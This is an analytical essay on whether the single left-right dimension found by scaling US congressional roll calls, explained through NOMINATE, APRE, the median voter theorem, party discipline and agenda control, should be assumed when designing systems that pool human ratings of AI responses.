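# Why the single dimension of legislative voting may not carry over to disputes over AI behavior

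## One-dimensional disagreement and the argument at issue

The spatial model of voting describes political disagreement by placing people and proposals in a common space, where each person tends to vote for the nearer proposal. Political scientists apply the model to roll calls, which record each legislator's yea or nay. They use these records to estimate legislators' positions, a procedure called scaling. For the US Congress, positions on a single line from left to right predict most votes, even though members vote on matters as different as taxes, abortion and defense.

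Some systems pool the judgments of large numbers of people. On the social network X, users rate notes that other users have written about misleading posts, and AI developers ask people to rate their models' responses. Designers of such systems must assume something about how people disagree, and some cite the finding about Congress as a reason to assume one dimension, meaning one independent line of disagreement. This inference is open to doubt because legislators work under unusual conditions. Party leaders press them to vote together, only selected questions reach the floor, and a single bill may cover dozens of subjects.

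### Votes that fit a line

Suppose that four voters, A to D, each vote on four items.

| Voter | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yea | yea | yea | nay |
| B | nay | yea | yea | nay |
| C | nay | nay | yea | yea |
| D | nay | nay | nay | yea |

This table fits one dimension, because the ordering A, B, C, D accounts for all sixteen votes. Every item has a cutpoint on the line, with the yeas on one side and the nays on the other. The cutpoint falls between A and B for item 1, between B and C for items 2 and 4, and between C and D for item 3. The yeas on item 4 come from the right end instead of the left, but this does not worsen the fit.

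If B votes nay on item 3, A and C oppose B and D on that item, while A and B oppose C and D on item 2. No ordering of the four voters along a line can produce both splits, because item 2 puts A and B at one end and item 3 would require A and C there. Adding a second dimension allows both splits. If the voters are at the corners of a square, with A and B on the left edge and A and C on the bottom edge, a vertical line separates the camps on item 2 and a horizontal line separates them on item 3.

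Real legislators have voted this way, taking positions that a single line could not represent together. *NOMINATE and American Political History*, a primer by Everson, Valelly and Wiseman on the best-known scaling method, gives the example of Southern Democrats in the 1930s, who sided with liberals on economic questions but voted against anti-lynching bills.

The same primer illustrates the ideal point, the position that a person is estimated to like best, with a moderate hawk whose ideal defense budget is $300 billion. The hawk likes a budget less the further it is from $300 billion in either direction. Given a choice between $250 billion and $400 billion, the hawk chooses $250 billion, which is $50 billion from the ideal point instead of $100 billion. A colleague with an ideal point of $350 billion chooses $400 billion. The cutpoint that separates the two legislators lies halfway between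 the two options, at $325 billion.

People do not always vote for the nearer option, of course. Everson and colleagues imagine the hawk voting for a low budget because a niece, who is a dove, has promised dinner and the opera in return. Scaling models therefore predict probabilities. In the version that Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, set out, the formula for one dimension is

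probability that person i votes yea on item j = Φ(αⱼ + βⱼγᵢ)

Here γᵢ is the person's ideal point, αⱼ reflects how attractive a yea is to someone at zero on the scale, and βⱼ reflects how sharply the item divides people at the two ends of the scale. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes 84 percent and 2 becomes 98 percent. A two-dimensional model gives each person two coordinates and each item two slopes, then multiplies each coordinate by its slope and adds the products.

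Nobody observes these quantities directly. In the method that Everson and colleagues explain, software searches for the combination of positions that would have made the actual votes most probable. They stress that the resulting scores are estimates inside a probability model and should not be taken as true values of anything real.

### Measuring the fit

The share of votes that a model predicts correctly is a poor measure of fit, since many votes are lopsided. If a chamber of 100 divides 95 to 5, guessing that everyone votes with the majority is right 95 percent of the time. A model with 96 percent accuracy makes four errors, only one fewer than that guess.

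For this reason political scientists use the aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, give the formula, which sums over all roll calls:

APRE = Σ(minority votes − model's errors) / Σ(minority votes)

Someone who always guessed the winning side would get only the minority votes wrong. An APRE of 0 means the model does no better than this guess, and an APRE of 1 means it makes no errors. Voteview, a site that distributes congressional scaling data, reports the same ratio for each roll call.

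In the altered table above, item 1 has one minority vote, and each of the other three items is a two-two tie, which counts as two, so the minority votes total seven. The ordering A, B, C, D still predicts every vote correctly except one on item 3, so the APRE is (7 − 1)/7, or about 0.86. That score is high even though no single line can reproduce the table exactly. The table has only sixteen votes, and one of them is enough to require another dimension for a perfect fit.

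Every added dimension gives a model more freedom to match the particular votes, including accidents such as the niece's dinner, so a perfect fit is not the right goal either. Held-out prediction guards against this. The researcher hides some of the votes, fits the model to the rest, and checks whether it predicts the hidden ones. Marble and Tyler hide single cells of the table, about 10 percent of them, chosen at random. Hiding a whole person or a whole item would leave the model no data from which to estimate that person's ideal point or that item's cutpoint. In the original table, a researcher could hide C's vote on item 1. C's other votes place C between B and D, and the cutpoint for item 1 lies between A and B, so the model correctly predicts a nay. A fuller version of the procedure divides all the cells into ten groups and hides each group in turn. An extra dimension is worth adding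 if it improves the predictions for hidden cells.

### Dimensions and constraint

Opinions can line up along one dimension and still be hard to predict. Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of dimensions from constraint, which is how well a person's position predicts their individual choices. Other scholars had often treated the two as the same. The term "constraint" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 described it as how successfully an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one they already knew.

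In regression terms, the number of dimensions resembles the number of explanatory variables a model needs, and constraint resembles the share of variation those variables explain. The unexplained variation is idiosyncratic. Marble and Tyler mention an otherwise frugal voter who favors generous unemployment benefits, perhaps because he or she was once unemployed. If many people have such private reasons, and the reasons differ from person to person, no common dimension can capture them.

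The formula shows how constraint differs from the number of dimensions. Suppose two populations each divide evenly on every item, so that α is 0 and a guess made without knowing anyone's position is right half the time. In the first population β is 2 for every item, and a person whose ideal point is 1 takes the expected side with a probability of 98 percent. In the second β is 0.3, and the probability is 62 percent. Both populations have exactly one dimension, but knowing a person's position improves the guess far more in the first. Constraint can also be high with two dimensions, as in the altered table, where they account for every vote without error.

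Poor prediction is therefore not evidence of further dimensions. If left-right position explains little of what people say about AI responses, then constraint along that dimension is low. To show that a second dimension exists, a researcher must identify one that improves the prediction of held-out ratings.

### The median and its fragility

The number of dimensions matters to designers largely because of a theorem about committees. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black considered voters with single-peaked preferences, meaning that the options lie on a line and each voter has one favorite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The hawk's views on defense budgets have this shape. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff 1991) summarizes Black's result that, under this condition, the median voter's favorite beats any alternative in a majority vote.

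Suppose five legislators want defense budgets of 200, 250, 300, 400 and 500 billion dollars. The median is 300. The three legislators at 300 or below prefer 300 to any larger sum, and the three at 300 or above prefer it to any smaller sum.

Choosing the median also gives nobody a reason to misreport. If each legislator submits a figure and the committee adopts the median, the one who wants 400 would change nothing by claiming 900, and claiming 200 would lower the outcome to 250, further from 400. Taking the average would reward misreporting. The average of the five honest figures is 330, and the same legislator could raise it to exactly 400 by claiming 750. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) also credits Black with this property of the median, and credits Hervé Moulin's 1980 work and a later paper by Barberà and Jackson with describing all the rules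 that share it. Moulin's rules add a few fixed ballots, which theorists call phantom voters, to the real ones and take the median of the whole set.

With a second dimension, there is generally no option that beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose three people are deciding how much to spend on two programs. The first wants to spend nothing on either, the second wants $4 billion for one program and nothing for the other, and the third wants the reverse. Each prefers plans closer to their favorite. If a plan is not on the straight line between two people's favorites, some other plan is closer to both, and those two people are a majority. The three favorites form a triangle, and no plan can be on all three of its sides, so every plan loses to some other plan.

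McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended earlier work by Charles Plott and showed that a point can withstand every majority only if the voters who would move it in any direction exactly balance those who would move it in the opposite direction. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, argued that even a modest variety of tastes is incompatible with the known conditions for a stable majority choice, which he judged hardly less restrictive than unanimity. Tovey proved that with an even number of voters in two dimensions, a case the classic theorems had left open, the probability of instability rises rapidly toward 1 as the number of voters grows. Aldrich and colleagues complain that political science models still assume exactly one dimension, often citing congressional scaling,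 even though the slightest departure from it removes the median on which the models' results depend.

The damage has limits, though. Caplin and Nalebuff give conditions under which the average voter's favorite is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64 percent of the votes instead of a bare majority. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) also covers rules that are safe from misreporting in several dimensions, provided that preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one dimension does not depend on the outcome on another. The three people above could take the median for each program separately. The result is zero for both, and nobody gains by lying. But two of the three would rather spend $2 billion on each program, so the rule selects a plan that would lose a majority vote to that one. With more than one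 dimension, a designer usually has to give up either protection against lying or a result that no majority would overturn, while a single dimension allows both.

There is a further gap between the scaling results and the theorem. Yes-or-no votes can fit one dimension perfectly even when the voters' preferences are not single-peaked. Imagine three budgets, low, middle and high, and three voters:

- Voter 1 prefers low to middle and middle to high.
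- Voter 2 prefers middle to high and high to low.
- Voter 3 prefers high to low and low to middle, perhaps from a belief that half-funded programs waste money.

Suppose the chamber holds two votes, middle against high and low against high. Voters 1 and 2 choose middle over high, and voters 2 and 3 choose high over low. The ordering 1, 2, 3 fits both votes, and the APRE is 1. If the chamber had also voted on low against middle, low would have won two to one, and no ordering of the voters would have fit all three votes. Low beats middle, middle beats high, and high beats low, so no budget beats both others. A voting record covers only the comparisons that were put to a vote, but the median result requires preferences over every pair of options.

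### The argument in premises

The case against carrying the congressional result over to AI has the following form.

1. Scaling of roll calls in the US Congress finds that one dimension predicts most votes.
2. Party discipline, agenda control and bundling produce part of that result.
3. People who rate the outputs of AI systems face none of these three constraints.
4. Therefore the result may not transfer to disputes over how AI systems should behave.

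Party discipline is pressure on legislators to vote with their party. Agenda control is the power to decide which questions come to a vote. Bundling combines several questions into one choice, as a bill or a party platform does.

Few scholars dispute that one dimension describes voting in Congress. Aldrich and colleagues, who doubt the usual interpretation, still report the standard answer as between one and two dimensions, and only one today. Scholars disagree about what produces this pattern. Everson and colleagues defend the low count against critics who find it implausible, but they also call one-dimensionality "very likely an artifact" of some political process.

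Each of the three constraints could be part of that process. In simulations by Aldrich and colleagues, two parties that stand far enough apart on even a few issues produce votes that seem to have one or two dimensions, whether the true number is one or fifteen. Agenda control could have a similar effect. In the example of the three budgets, whoever keeps the third vote off the floor also keeps the evidence of a second dimension out of the record. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* (Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl, 2015) reports an effect of bundling: the number of dimensions researchers observe depends partly on whether they pool all votes or group them by bill and policy area. *Why the Political World is Flat* (McMurray, 2019) presents a theoretical model of elections in which consistent bundling of issues reduces decisions with many dimensions to a single one. In McMurray's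 model, however, the only stable outcome bundles issues that are logically related. If he is right, some of the effect of bundling in politics reflects real connections between questions, which would exist for AI raters too.

The weakest premise is that raters face none of the constraints that legislators face. Raters have no party whip, but a company or research team chooses the prompts and responses they see, which is a form of agenda control even if its purpose is not to hold a majority together. Raters may also have to give one verdict on a complete response, which combines factual claims, tone, length and perhaps a refusal. It would be safer to claim only that the constraints on raters are weaker than those on legislators, or that they work differently.

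Even if all its premises are granted, the argument establishes only that the number of dimensions is an open question outside legislatures, not that disputes over AI have many. In practice, it is a reason not to fix the number in advance. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of X's Community Notes, applies the caution of Aldrich and colleagues to rating systems of this kind: if a system is built around one dimension, its own output cannot reveal that it has left others out.

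The main reply is that ideology organizes people's opinions whether or not an institution, such as a party whip, constrains them. A person's views on taxes, for example, are often a good guide to their views on immigration. The best evidence for this reply comes from Marble and Tyler, who found that one dimension also best described the American public's survey answers. However, it predicted only about 20 percent of the answers that a model without ideal points missed, compared with about two thirds for politicians. On this view, Congress is an unusually clear instance of a general pattern, and a designer who assumes one dimension is making a reasonable bet.

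A defender of the argument can reply that survey respondents live in a country where two parties have already sorted the issues into packages. Citizens may learn from the parties which opinions go together, so the institutions would shape opinion indirectly. This reply is plausible, but it helps the designer more than the critic. People who have absorbed the parties' packages apply them when they rate an AI response, so the single dimension could transfer, at least on political subjects. The reply gives much less reason to expect one dimension in disagreements about whether a response is too long or a refusal too cautious, where the parties have no established positions.

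Evidence can inform this dispute because discipline, agenda control and bundling do not always occur together. Leaders in the US House control the agenda more tightly than leaders in the Senate. Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan, and the Confederate Congress of the 1860s had no organized parties. Survey respondents and users who rate notes on X have no party leader to follow, but they do not choose everything they are asked to judge. If a single dimension persists where a constraint is missing, that constraint is not necessary to produce it. If more dimensions appear, the constraint is more likely to be a cause of the single dimension. However, the cases also differ in period, subject and method of measurement, and no two of them cleanly isolate one constraint.

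## The US Senate and party polarization

Research on the Senate has focused on the role of the parties. Senators may hold opinions that line up from left to right, or they may simply vote with their party, and either would produce a similar voting record.

### How NOMINATE estimates positions

The best-known scaling method is NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, applied it to every Congress from 1789 to 1985. They gave each legislator an ideal point and each roll call two points, one for the policy that a yea would bring about and one for the policy that would follow from a nay. The value of a policy to a legislator depends on its distance d from the ideal point:

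u = s × exp(−d²/8)

The constant s sets how much distance matters relative to chance. The probability of a yea is then

exp(u for yea) / (exp(u for yea) + exp(u for nay))

Suppose that positions run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, that a yea leads to a policy at 0.3 and a nay to one at −0.3, and that s is 15.75, a typical estimate. The cutpoint is then 0. A senator at 0.5 has a 76 percent chance of voting yea, and a senator at 0.1 has a 56 percent chance. Most errors should therefore come from senators near the cutpoint, as they did in the votes that Poole and Rosenthal plotted.

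Ideal points would be easy to estimate if the policies had known positions, and the reverse is also true. With neither set of positions known in advance, NOMINATE alternates between the two problems:

1. The program calculates how often each pair of legislators voted the same way and converts this share into a distance. Two senators who agreed on 90 percent of votes start 0.2 apart, and two who agreed on 20 percent start 1.6 apart. These distances give a rough map of the chamber.
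2. Keeping the legislators fixed, the program finds the two policy points for each roll call that make the recorded votes most probable.
3. Keeping the roll calls fixed, it finds the ideal point that makes each legislator's votes most probable. If the model has more dimensions, it repeats steps 2 and 3 for each of them.
4. It re-estimates s and returns to step 2, stopping when another round hardly changes the positions.

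A senator who always votes on the liberal side belongs at the left end, but the votes do not show how far left, so the program limits how far out it places them. Lopsided roll calls cause a similar problem, so Poole and Rosenthal dropped those with less than 2.5 percent of the votes on the minority side.

The program has no information about parties or the content of bills. Researchers add the labels "left" and "right" after they see who is at each end.

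### The case for one or two dimensions

The data covered 70,234 roll calls and more than ten million votes. A one-dimensional model that gave each legislator a single fixed position classified about 80 percent of the votes correctly. Adding a second dimension raised accuracy by about three percentage points, and letting legislators' positions change steadily during their careers raised it by one more. In the Senate, a third dimension would have added another point but would have required 77,479 extra parameters.

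Poole and Rosenthal also compared the two dimensions by using each one alone to classify votes, with cutpoints chosen to minimize errors. In the average House, the first dimension classified 84.3 percent of votes correctly and the second 70.8 percent. Always guessing the majority side would have been right 66.7 percent of the time, so the first dimension eliminated about half of the errors from that method and the second about an eighth. The Senate figures were similar.

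A single dimension can classify many votes correctly even in a chamber with two real dimensions, because most issues involve the first dimension to some extent. Poole and Rosenthal therefore calculated how well one dimension would do if legislators' ideal points filled a circle evenly and legislators made errors at the observed rate. It would classify 69.4 percent of votes correctly, well short of the actual 80 percent.

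Poole and Rosenthal also tested whether different subjects formed distinct dimensions. They divided the 1,540 roll calls of the 1977–78 House into government management, social welfare, foreign and defense policy, and a remainder, and scaled each group separately. Members who were close together on one subject tended to be close together on the others. The distances between members correlated at about 0.9 among management, welfare, and the remainder, and foreign and defense policy correlated with those three at between 0.7 and 0.8. Congresses with more varied agendas were also not significantly more likely to need a second dimension.

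Legislators' positions were also stable, and hardly moved after the Second World War. Congress changed mainly when new members replaced old ones. Even the Great Depression, which brought many liberals into Congress, did not produce a new line of conflict.

This stability made prediction possible. In 1987 the Senate voted on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. Arlen Specter, a moderate Republican, had announced that he would oppose Bork, and Charles Grassley, a more conservative Republican, that he would support him, so the cutpoint had to lie between them. Using positions estimated from 1985 votes, Poole and Rosenthal showed that the model would have forecast a defeat by 59 to 41. Bork lost by 58 to 42, and the model correctly predicted 93 of the 100 votes. This comes close to held-out prediction, but it gives little evidence of whether senators voted by ideology or by party. Six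 Republicans opposed Bork and two Democrats supported him, so party labels alone would have correctly predicted 92 votes.

The exceptions to the low-dimensional pattern also suggest that parties help produce it. The model fit poorly between 1815 and 1825, after the Federalist party collapsed, and again in the early 1850s, when the Whigs were breaking up over slavery. It fit especially well around 1900, when party leadership was strong. From the 1940s to about 1970, votes on civil rights required a second dimension because they divided Southern Democrats from Northern ones. The Senate's final vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 followed the second dimension almost exactly.

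Poole and Rosenthal wrote that readers could think of one dimension as running from strong loyalty to one party to strong loyalty to the other, and that loyalty to a party and loyalty to an ideology both lead to consistent votes. They did not claim to have separated the two. Their model also does not explain how a new question comes to divide legislators from left to right. For example, it could not explain why the Senate rejected Bork after unanimously confirming Antonin Scalia, who was perhaps equally conservative.

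### Simulated chambers with polarized parties

The 69.4 percent calculation assumed that legislators were spread evenly, with no gap between the parties. Aldrich and colleagues studied how such a gap affects scaling by building artificial chambers with a known number of dimensions and checking whether NOMINATE could recover that number.

Each chamber had 101 members, with 51 in one party and 50 in the other. The number of true dimensions ranged from 1 to 10, with further runs at 15 and 20. In the runs with many dimensions, each dimension stood for a fairly specific policy area, such as crime or national security. On every dimension, members' ideal points followed a bell curve around their party's average, with a standard deviation of 1. Aldrich and colleagues then set the two averages 0 to 7 apart on one to four dimensions and left the parties alike on the rest. On a dimension where the averages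 are 3 apart, about 7 percent of each party's members are nearer to the other party's average than to their own.

For each roll call, the computer picked a status quo and a proposal at random from the whole policy space. Members voted for the option nearer to their own position, with some random error. The researchers generated 5,000 roll calls for each chamber and randomly kept 525 of those that were not close to unanimous, which was the average number for the Senate between 1945 and 2010. They also varied the amount of error and the size of the policy space, for 3,600 runs in total. No leader put pressure on members or selected the questions, and the parties differed only in what their members preferred.

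Aldrich and colleagues compared their simulated chambers with the actual Senate, using the range of its APRE values from 1945 to 2010. They counted a simulated chamber as resembling the Senate if one dimension fit its votes as well as it fit the Senate's, and if further dimensions improved the fit as little.

When the parties were not separated, only chambers with one to three true dimensions passed this test. The fit of a single dimension fell quickly as the true number of dimensions rose. NOMINATE therefore does not find a single dimension in every set of votes, and it recovers the true number well when that number is low.

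But when the parties were a distance of 3 apart, chambers with one, seven or fifteen dimensions could all look like the Senate. As the distance grew, the one-dimensional fit improved and the gain from a second dimension fell toward zero. A distance of 3 is not extreme, since the gap between the parties in the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War, was similar to a distance of 3 or 4. The effect was weaker when the parties differed on only one dimension, and some of those chambers had a much poorer one-dimensional fit than the others.

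Voting records can hide disagreements within a party. Suppose that on taxes, all members of one party are at 2 and all members of the other are at −2, while on farm policy both parties have members at every position from −1 to 1. A bill changes both policies by equal amounts, and members support it if their two positions add up to more than zero. The totals run from 1 to 3 in the first party and from −3 to −1 in the second, so the vote splits exactly along party lines even though members of the same party disagree about farm policy.

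This example works because the bill covers both subjects. The simulated roll calls also combine subjects, since the computer draws each option from the whole policy space and every vote changes policy on all the dimensions at once. In that sense the simulations include bundling, even though they exclude discipline and agenda control. Aldrich and colleagues mention limiting each roll call to one dimension, as powerful committees might, but they used random proposals because a selective agenda would introduce its own biases.

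If every vote concerned a single policy area, votes on farms would divide both parties internally. With enough such votes, scaling would need another dimension to predict them. The civil rights era is consistent with this. The parties were already moderately far apart, but repeated votes on a subject that divided the Democrats still revealed a second dimension.

### Scaling each party separately

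If the gap between parties hides other disagreements, those disagreements should reappear when a researcher scales each party separately, and in the simulations they did. The fit within a party depended on the true number of dimensions and hardly at all on the distance between the parties. With four true dimensions and a wide gap, however, the method tended to indicate only three.

Aldrich and colleagues then scaled Democratic and Republican senators separately for each Congress from 1945 to 2010. For each party, they left out nearly unanimous votes and ran the analysis only if more than fifty roll calls remained. For the whole Senate, one dimension has explained a growing share of votes since the 1960s. Within the parties, they found no comparable trend, and the number of dimensions may even have risen slightly in recent years. The Senate looked more like a simulated five-dimensional chamber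 with a widening party gap than a simulated one-dimensional chamber. Aldrich and colleagues concluded that the parties had moved apart without any clear fall in the number of dimensions.

They acknowledge that this comparison is not a formal statistical test. It also assumes that questions dividing a party reach the floor at random, but party leaders may have reasons to keep those questions off the floor.

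If party determined how senators voted and the rest were random, one dimension would fit poorly within each party, and no other dimension would exist. Aldrich and colleagues reply that senators keep fairly consistent positions relative to other members of their own party, so the variation within parties cannot be just noise. This is a good reply to the claim that party explains everything, but it does not establish that there are several dimensions, because one lasting left-right ordering within each party would produce the same consistency.

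Aldrich and colleagues judged the number of dimensions by how well models fit the votes used to estimate them, and they describe choosing an adequate number as a judgment call. Testing the models on held-out votes within each party would help. Without that test, the Senate analysis is good evidence that the rise in one-dimensional fit comes from the gap between parties, but weaker evidence that senators' preferences have many dimensions.

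Aldrich and colleagues object to treating the single dimension as a complete account of what senators disagree about, but not to using it for prediction.

### Polarization without party leaders

The simulations create a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. Designers cite the voting record as evidence of a single dimension, but several dimensions could have produced it. On the other side, the simulated legislators had no party leaders, just as raters have none, and their polarized preferences were still enough to produce a record that looks one-dimensional.

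A pool of raters could therefore produce a misleading single dimension too. Raters might form two camps over how an AI system should treat several political subjects, while within each camp some prefer short answers and others long ones. If they give each response one overall verdict, the political division could dominate the ratings, as taxes dominated farm policy in the example above. Scaling would then find one dimension, and the disagreement about length would look like error.

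The simulations do not show that this happens in any actual pool of raters. It would require a wide gap between the camps, probably on more than one issue, and verdicts that combine those issues with others. The simulations give less reason to expect a false single dimension if raters are not polarized, or if they judge length and political content separately. A designer can check for this problem by scaling each camp separately, as Aldrich and colleagues did with the Senate's parties.

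One dimension may be enough for a system that predicts which responses a rater will approve, but a designer who wants to know what people disagree about, or to find a response that both camps would accept, needs the dimensions that the main division hides.

### Teamsmanship and party discipline

The simulated legislators voted for what they preferred, apart from random error. Real senators may have other reasons to vote with their party. Lee (2009) argues in *Beyond Ideology* that many partisan disputes in the Senate come from competition for power. Democrats and Republicans often fight over matters on which liberals and conservatives broadly agree, because a success for one party can weaken the other. Lee calls this teamsmanship.

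To support the argument, Lee separated Senate disputes about ideological questions from the many that had no ideological content. Votes on how to distribute federal benefits, for example, may have no obvious liberal or conservative side, yet many divide the parties and fit the same left-right line. On this account, any issue that divides the parties will fit the first dimension, whatever their reasons. Lee also devotes a chapter to presidential leadership as a source of partisan conflict.

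The critic of the AI analogy has a better argument from teamsmanship than from polarization. Raters do not run for office and have no majority to win, so they lack the senators' reason to oppose something merely because the other side proposed it. They may still identify with a party and react to political cues in a response, but most responses contain none. As Aldrich and colleagues point out, however, standard scaling cannot measure how much of the Senate's pattern comes from teamsmanship. Party-line voting looks much the same whether the parties disagree about many issues or are only competing.

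In *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001) looked for party pressure in the postwar House. If leaders make members vote against their own preferences, two members with the same ideal point but different parties should sometimes vote differently. A single cutting line, which separates the expected yeas from the expected nays, would misclassify one of them. McCarty and colleagues allowed each party its own cutting line and found that this improved the fit only slightly.

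They were responding in part to James Snyder and Tim Groseclose, who had estimated party influence by a different method and found more of it. *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach*, an appendix to the 2001 article, tested that method on artificial votes by members who followed only their own preferences, and found that it was still likely to indicate party influence. According to a note on the appendix, Snyder and Groseclose's published reply to the article did not discuss these simulations.

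McCarty and colleagues also found that when members switched parties, their ideal points moved. A member who switches usually represents the same place as before and is unlikely to acquire a new set of convictions at that moment. The move therefore suggests that party membership itself affects votes on a wide range of questions, even though the small gain from separate cutting lines seems to point to weak discipline.

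The two findings are compatible because steady party pressure looks like a change in preference. Suppose a party moves its members 0.3 to the right on every vote. A member whose own views are at 0.1 then votes like someone at 0.4, and NOMINATE estimates an ideal point of 0.4. One cutting line is still enough for both parties, since the estimated position already includes the pressure. Separate lines mainly detect pressure that changes from vote to vote. An ideal point estimated from roll calls therefore summarizes how a member votes, which may partly reflect party discipline.

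The evidence from switchers is also limited because members choose when to leave a party, and some may leave because their views or electoral prospects are already changing. Legislators can change their positions without switching parties. Poole and Rosenthal give the example of Senator Richard Schweiker, a Republican who went from weak liberal to strong conservative after Ronald Reagan chose him as his running mate in 1976. Ambition and a new audience may have changed his voting in the way that joining a new party changes the voting of others.

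Later studies tried to separate party pressure from members' own preferences with more direct information. *Unbundling Polarization*, by Canen, Kendall and Trebbi, used whip counts from 1977 to 1986, which are party leaders' private tallies of how members intend to vote. Comparing these counts with roll calls can show where members' final votes differed from their intentions, which roll calls alone cannot. *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization* (2020), by the same economists, applied a model that includes party leaders to Congress from 1927 to 2018. It found that leaders' influence was a growing cause of polarization, particularly since the 1970s, and attributed about 65 percent of the polarization in 2018 roll calls to party discipline.

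The 65 percent estimate refers to the distance between the parties, not to how well a single dimension fits the votes, and it depends on the model's assumptions about how leaders and members behave. Together with the simulations by Aldrich and colleagues, it suggests that discipline may contribute to a single dimension indirectly, because leaders push the parties further apart in their votes and the wider gap hides other disagreements. If the estimate is roughly right, senators' own opinions are much less polarized than their votes. Raters are divided only by their opinions, so they would be less likely than senators to become so far apart that other dimensions disappear.

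## The US House, agenda control and bundled bills

The simulated senators voted on proposals that a computer drew at random, but no real legislature works this way. In the House of Representatives, majority party leaders largely decide which questions members vote on, and they have good reason to leave out those that would divide their party. They can also bundle several questions into one bill.

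### How questions stay off the floor

Most major bills need a special rule before the full House considers them. The Rules Committee, where the majority party holds well over half the seats, writes the rule, and the House votes on whether to adopt it. An open rule lets members propose amendments freely. A closed rule allows none, and a structured rule allows only those the committee has listed. Leaders can also decline to schedule a bill.

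The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins compare the majority party to a cartel that uses these powers to protect its members. On their account, leaders never schedule a bill if most of the party prefers existing policy, even if the bill would pass.

Suppose the majority party has 240 of the 435 seats, and 110 of its members support a trade agreement while 130 oppose it. In the minority party, 150 of 195 members support it. The agreement would pass by 260 to 175, but most of the majority party would lose, so its leaders do not hold the vote. They also have little reason to schedule a bill restricting trade, because the same 260 members would defeat it after a debate that exposed the party's division. If the parties oppose each other on everything that does come to a vote, the roll calls fit one dimension and do not show the disagreement over trade.

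Scaling each party separately often recovered hidden disagreements in the Senate simulations, but it does not help here because there are no votes on trade to scale.

Agenda control also adds party-line votes to the record, because the House must vote on the rules. A member who favors an amendment may still support a rule that excludes it, out of loyalty to the party. *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, which covers the House from 1877 to 1999, found party influence in all but one Congress. The influence was greater on procedural votes and on other votes where theorists expect leaders to apply pressure. Agenda control therefore depends partly on party discipline. If the 110 supporters of the trade agreement voted against every rule that excluded it, their leaders could not keep it out for long.

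The Rules Committee has sometimes worked against the majority party. Before the House enlarged it in 1961, conservative Southern Democrats on the committee often joined Republicans to block bills that most Democrats wanted, including civil rights bills.

Leaders sometimes have to allow a vote that splits their party. *Dimensionality in Congressional Voting* (Ringenberg, 2012) describes how Speaker Nancy Pelosi needed nearly every Democrat to pass the health care bill that became the Affordable Care Act. About 40 Democrats threatened to block it over abortion funding, so Pelosi allowed a vote on an amendment restricting that funding. The amendment passed with the support of 64 Democrats, some of whom had more liberal scores than Barack Obama on the usual scale. Party leaders can keep a divisive question off the floor only while the members who care about it lack the votes to defeat something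 the leaders want.

### Evidence that the agenda hides dimensions

Political scientists became interested in these procedures as a way to explain why congressional policy is not in constant upheaval, even though some majority can overturn almost any policy when there are several dimensions. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* describes the best-known explanation, Kenneth Shepsle's idea of a structure-induced equilibrium. House decisions seldom come from pure majority voting on the floor, because procedures restrict the available choices. If Shepsle is right, a legislature with many dimensions of disagreement and effective procedures could produce a voting record with only one dimension.

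Snyder (1992), in *Committee Power, Structure-Induced Equilibria, and Roll Call Voting*, analyzed how institutions of this kind affect scaling. According to Talbert and Potoski (2002), in *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, he found that if the true number of dimensions is between two and four, a well-chosen single dimension can still classify 78 to 87 percent of floor votes correctly. Poole and Rosenthal's figure of about 80 percent from real votes falls in this range. Their benchmark for a chamber spread evenly over two dimensions was well below 80 percent, but it did not include gatekeeping, the power to keep proposals off the floor. Snyder's result shows that 80 percent accuracy is compatible with several dimensions, but not that Congress has several.

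In *Partisan Agenda Control and the Dimensionality of Congress*, Dougherty, Lynch and Madonna compared measures of party control with measures of how one-dimensional House voting was from 1875 to 1997, both for whole Congresses and for individual roll calls. They argue that control through the Rules Committee and other techniques can make a multidimensional Congress appear more one-dimensional. Ringenberg, citing a 2010 version of the study, summarizes it as finding that strong majority parties used their agenda powers to hold back dimensions that would otherwise have appeared.

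The long period is useful because the strength of party leaders varied greatly over it, but it covers only about 60 Congresses. Leaders also tend to be strong when the parties are far apart, so a correlation across Congresses could reflect polarization instead of agenda control. Comparing roll calls within the same Congress can help, since the gap between the parties is the same for all of them.

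Clinton (2007), in *Lawmaking and Roll Calls*, raises the more basic problem that roll calls are partly a consequence of the lawmaking process researchers use them to explain. A party may look united in the record because its leaders avoided every question that would have divided it, and using that apparent unity to explain the voting pattern would then be circular.

One way around this problem is to study what members do before leaders choose what gets a vote. The political scientist Andrew Ballard points out in American University's *SPA Professor Examines Agenda Control in House and Senate* that only a tiny percentage of bills ever get a vote. But members can cosponsor a bill as soon as a colleague introduces it. Talbert and Potoski applied NOMINATE to cosponsorship and floor votes in the House from 1993 to 1996. For 1993 and 1994, they had 1,094 roll calls and 3,303 bills with at least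 one cosponsor. They counted an added dimension as significant if it raised the APRE by more than two percentage points.

By this standard, cosponsorship had four dimensions in 1993–94 and three in 1995–96. The main one followed party. The others broadly concerned crime, foreign affairs and civil rights; agriculture and the environment; and fiscal policy. Floor voting would have two dimensions by Talbert and Potoski's own threshold, since the second also raised the APRE by more than two points, although they describe it as one-dimensional. The difference between cosponsorship and floor voting is therefore smaller than their summary suggests.

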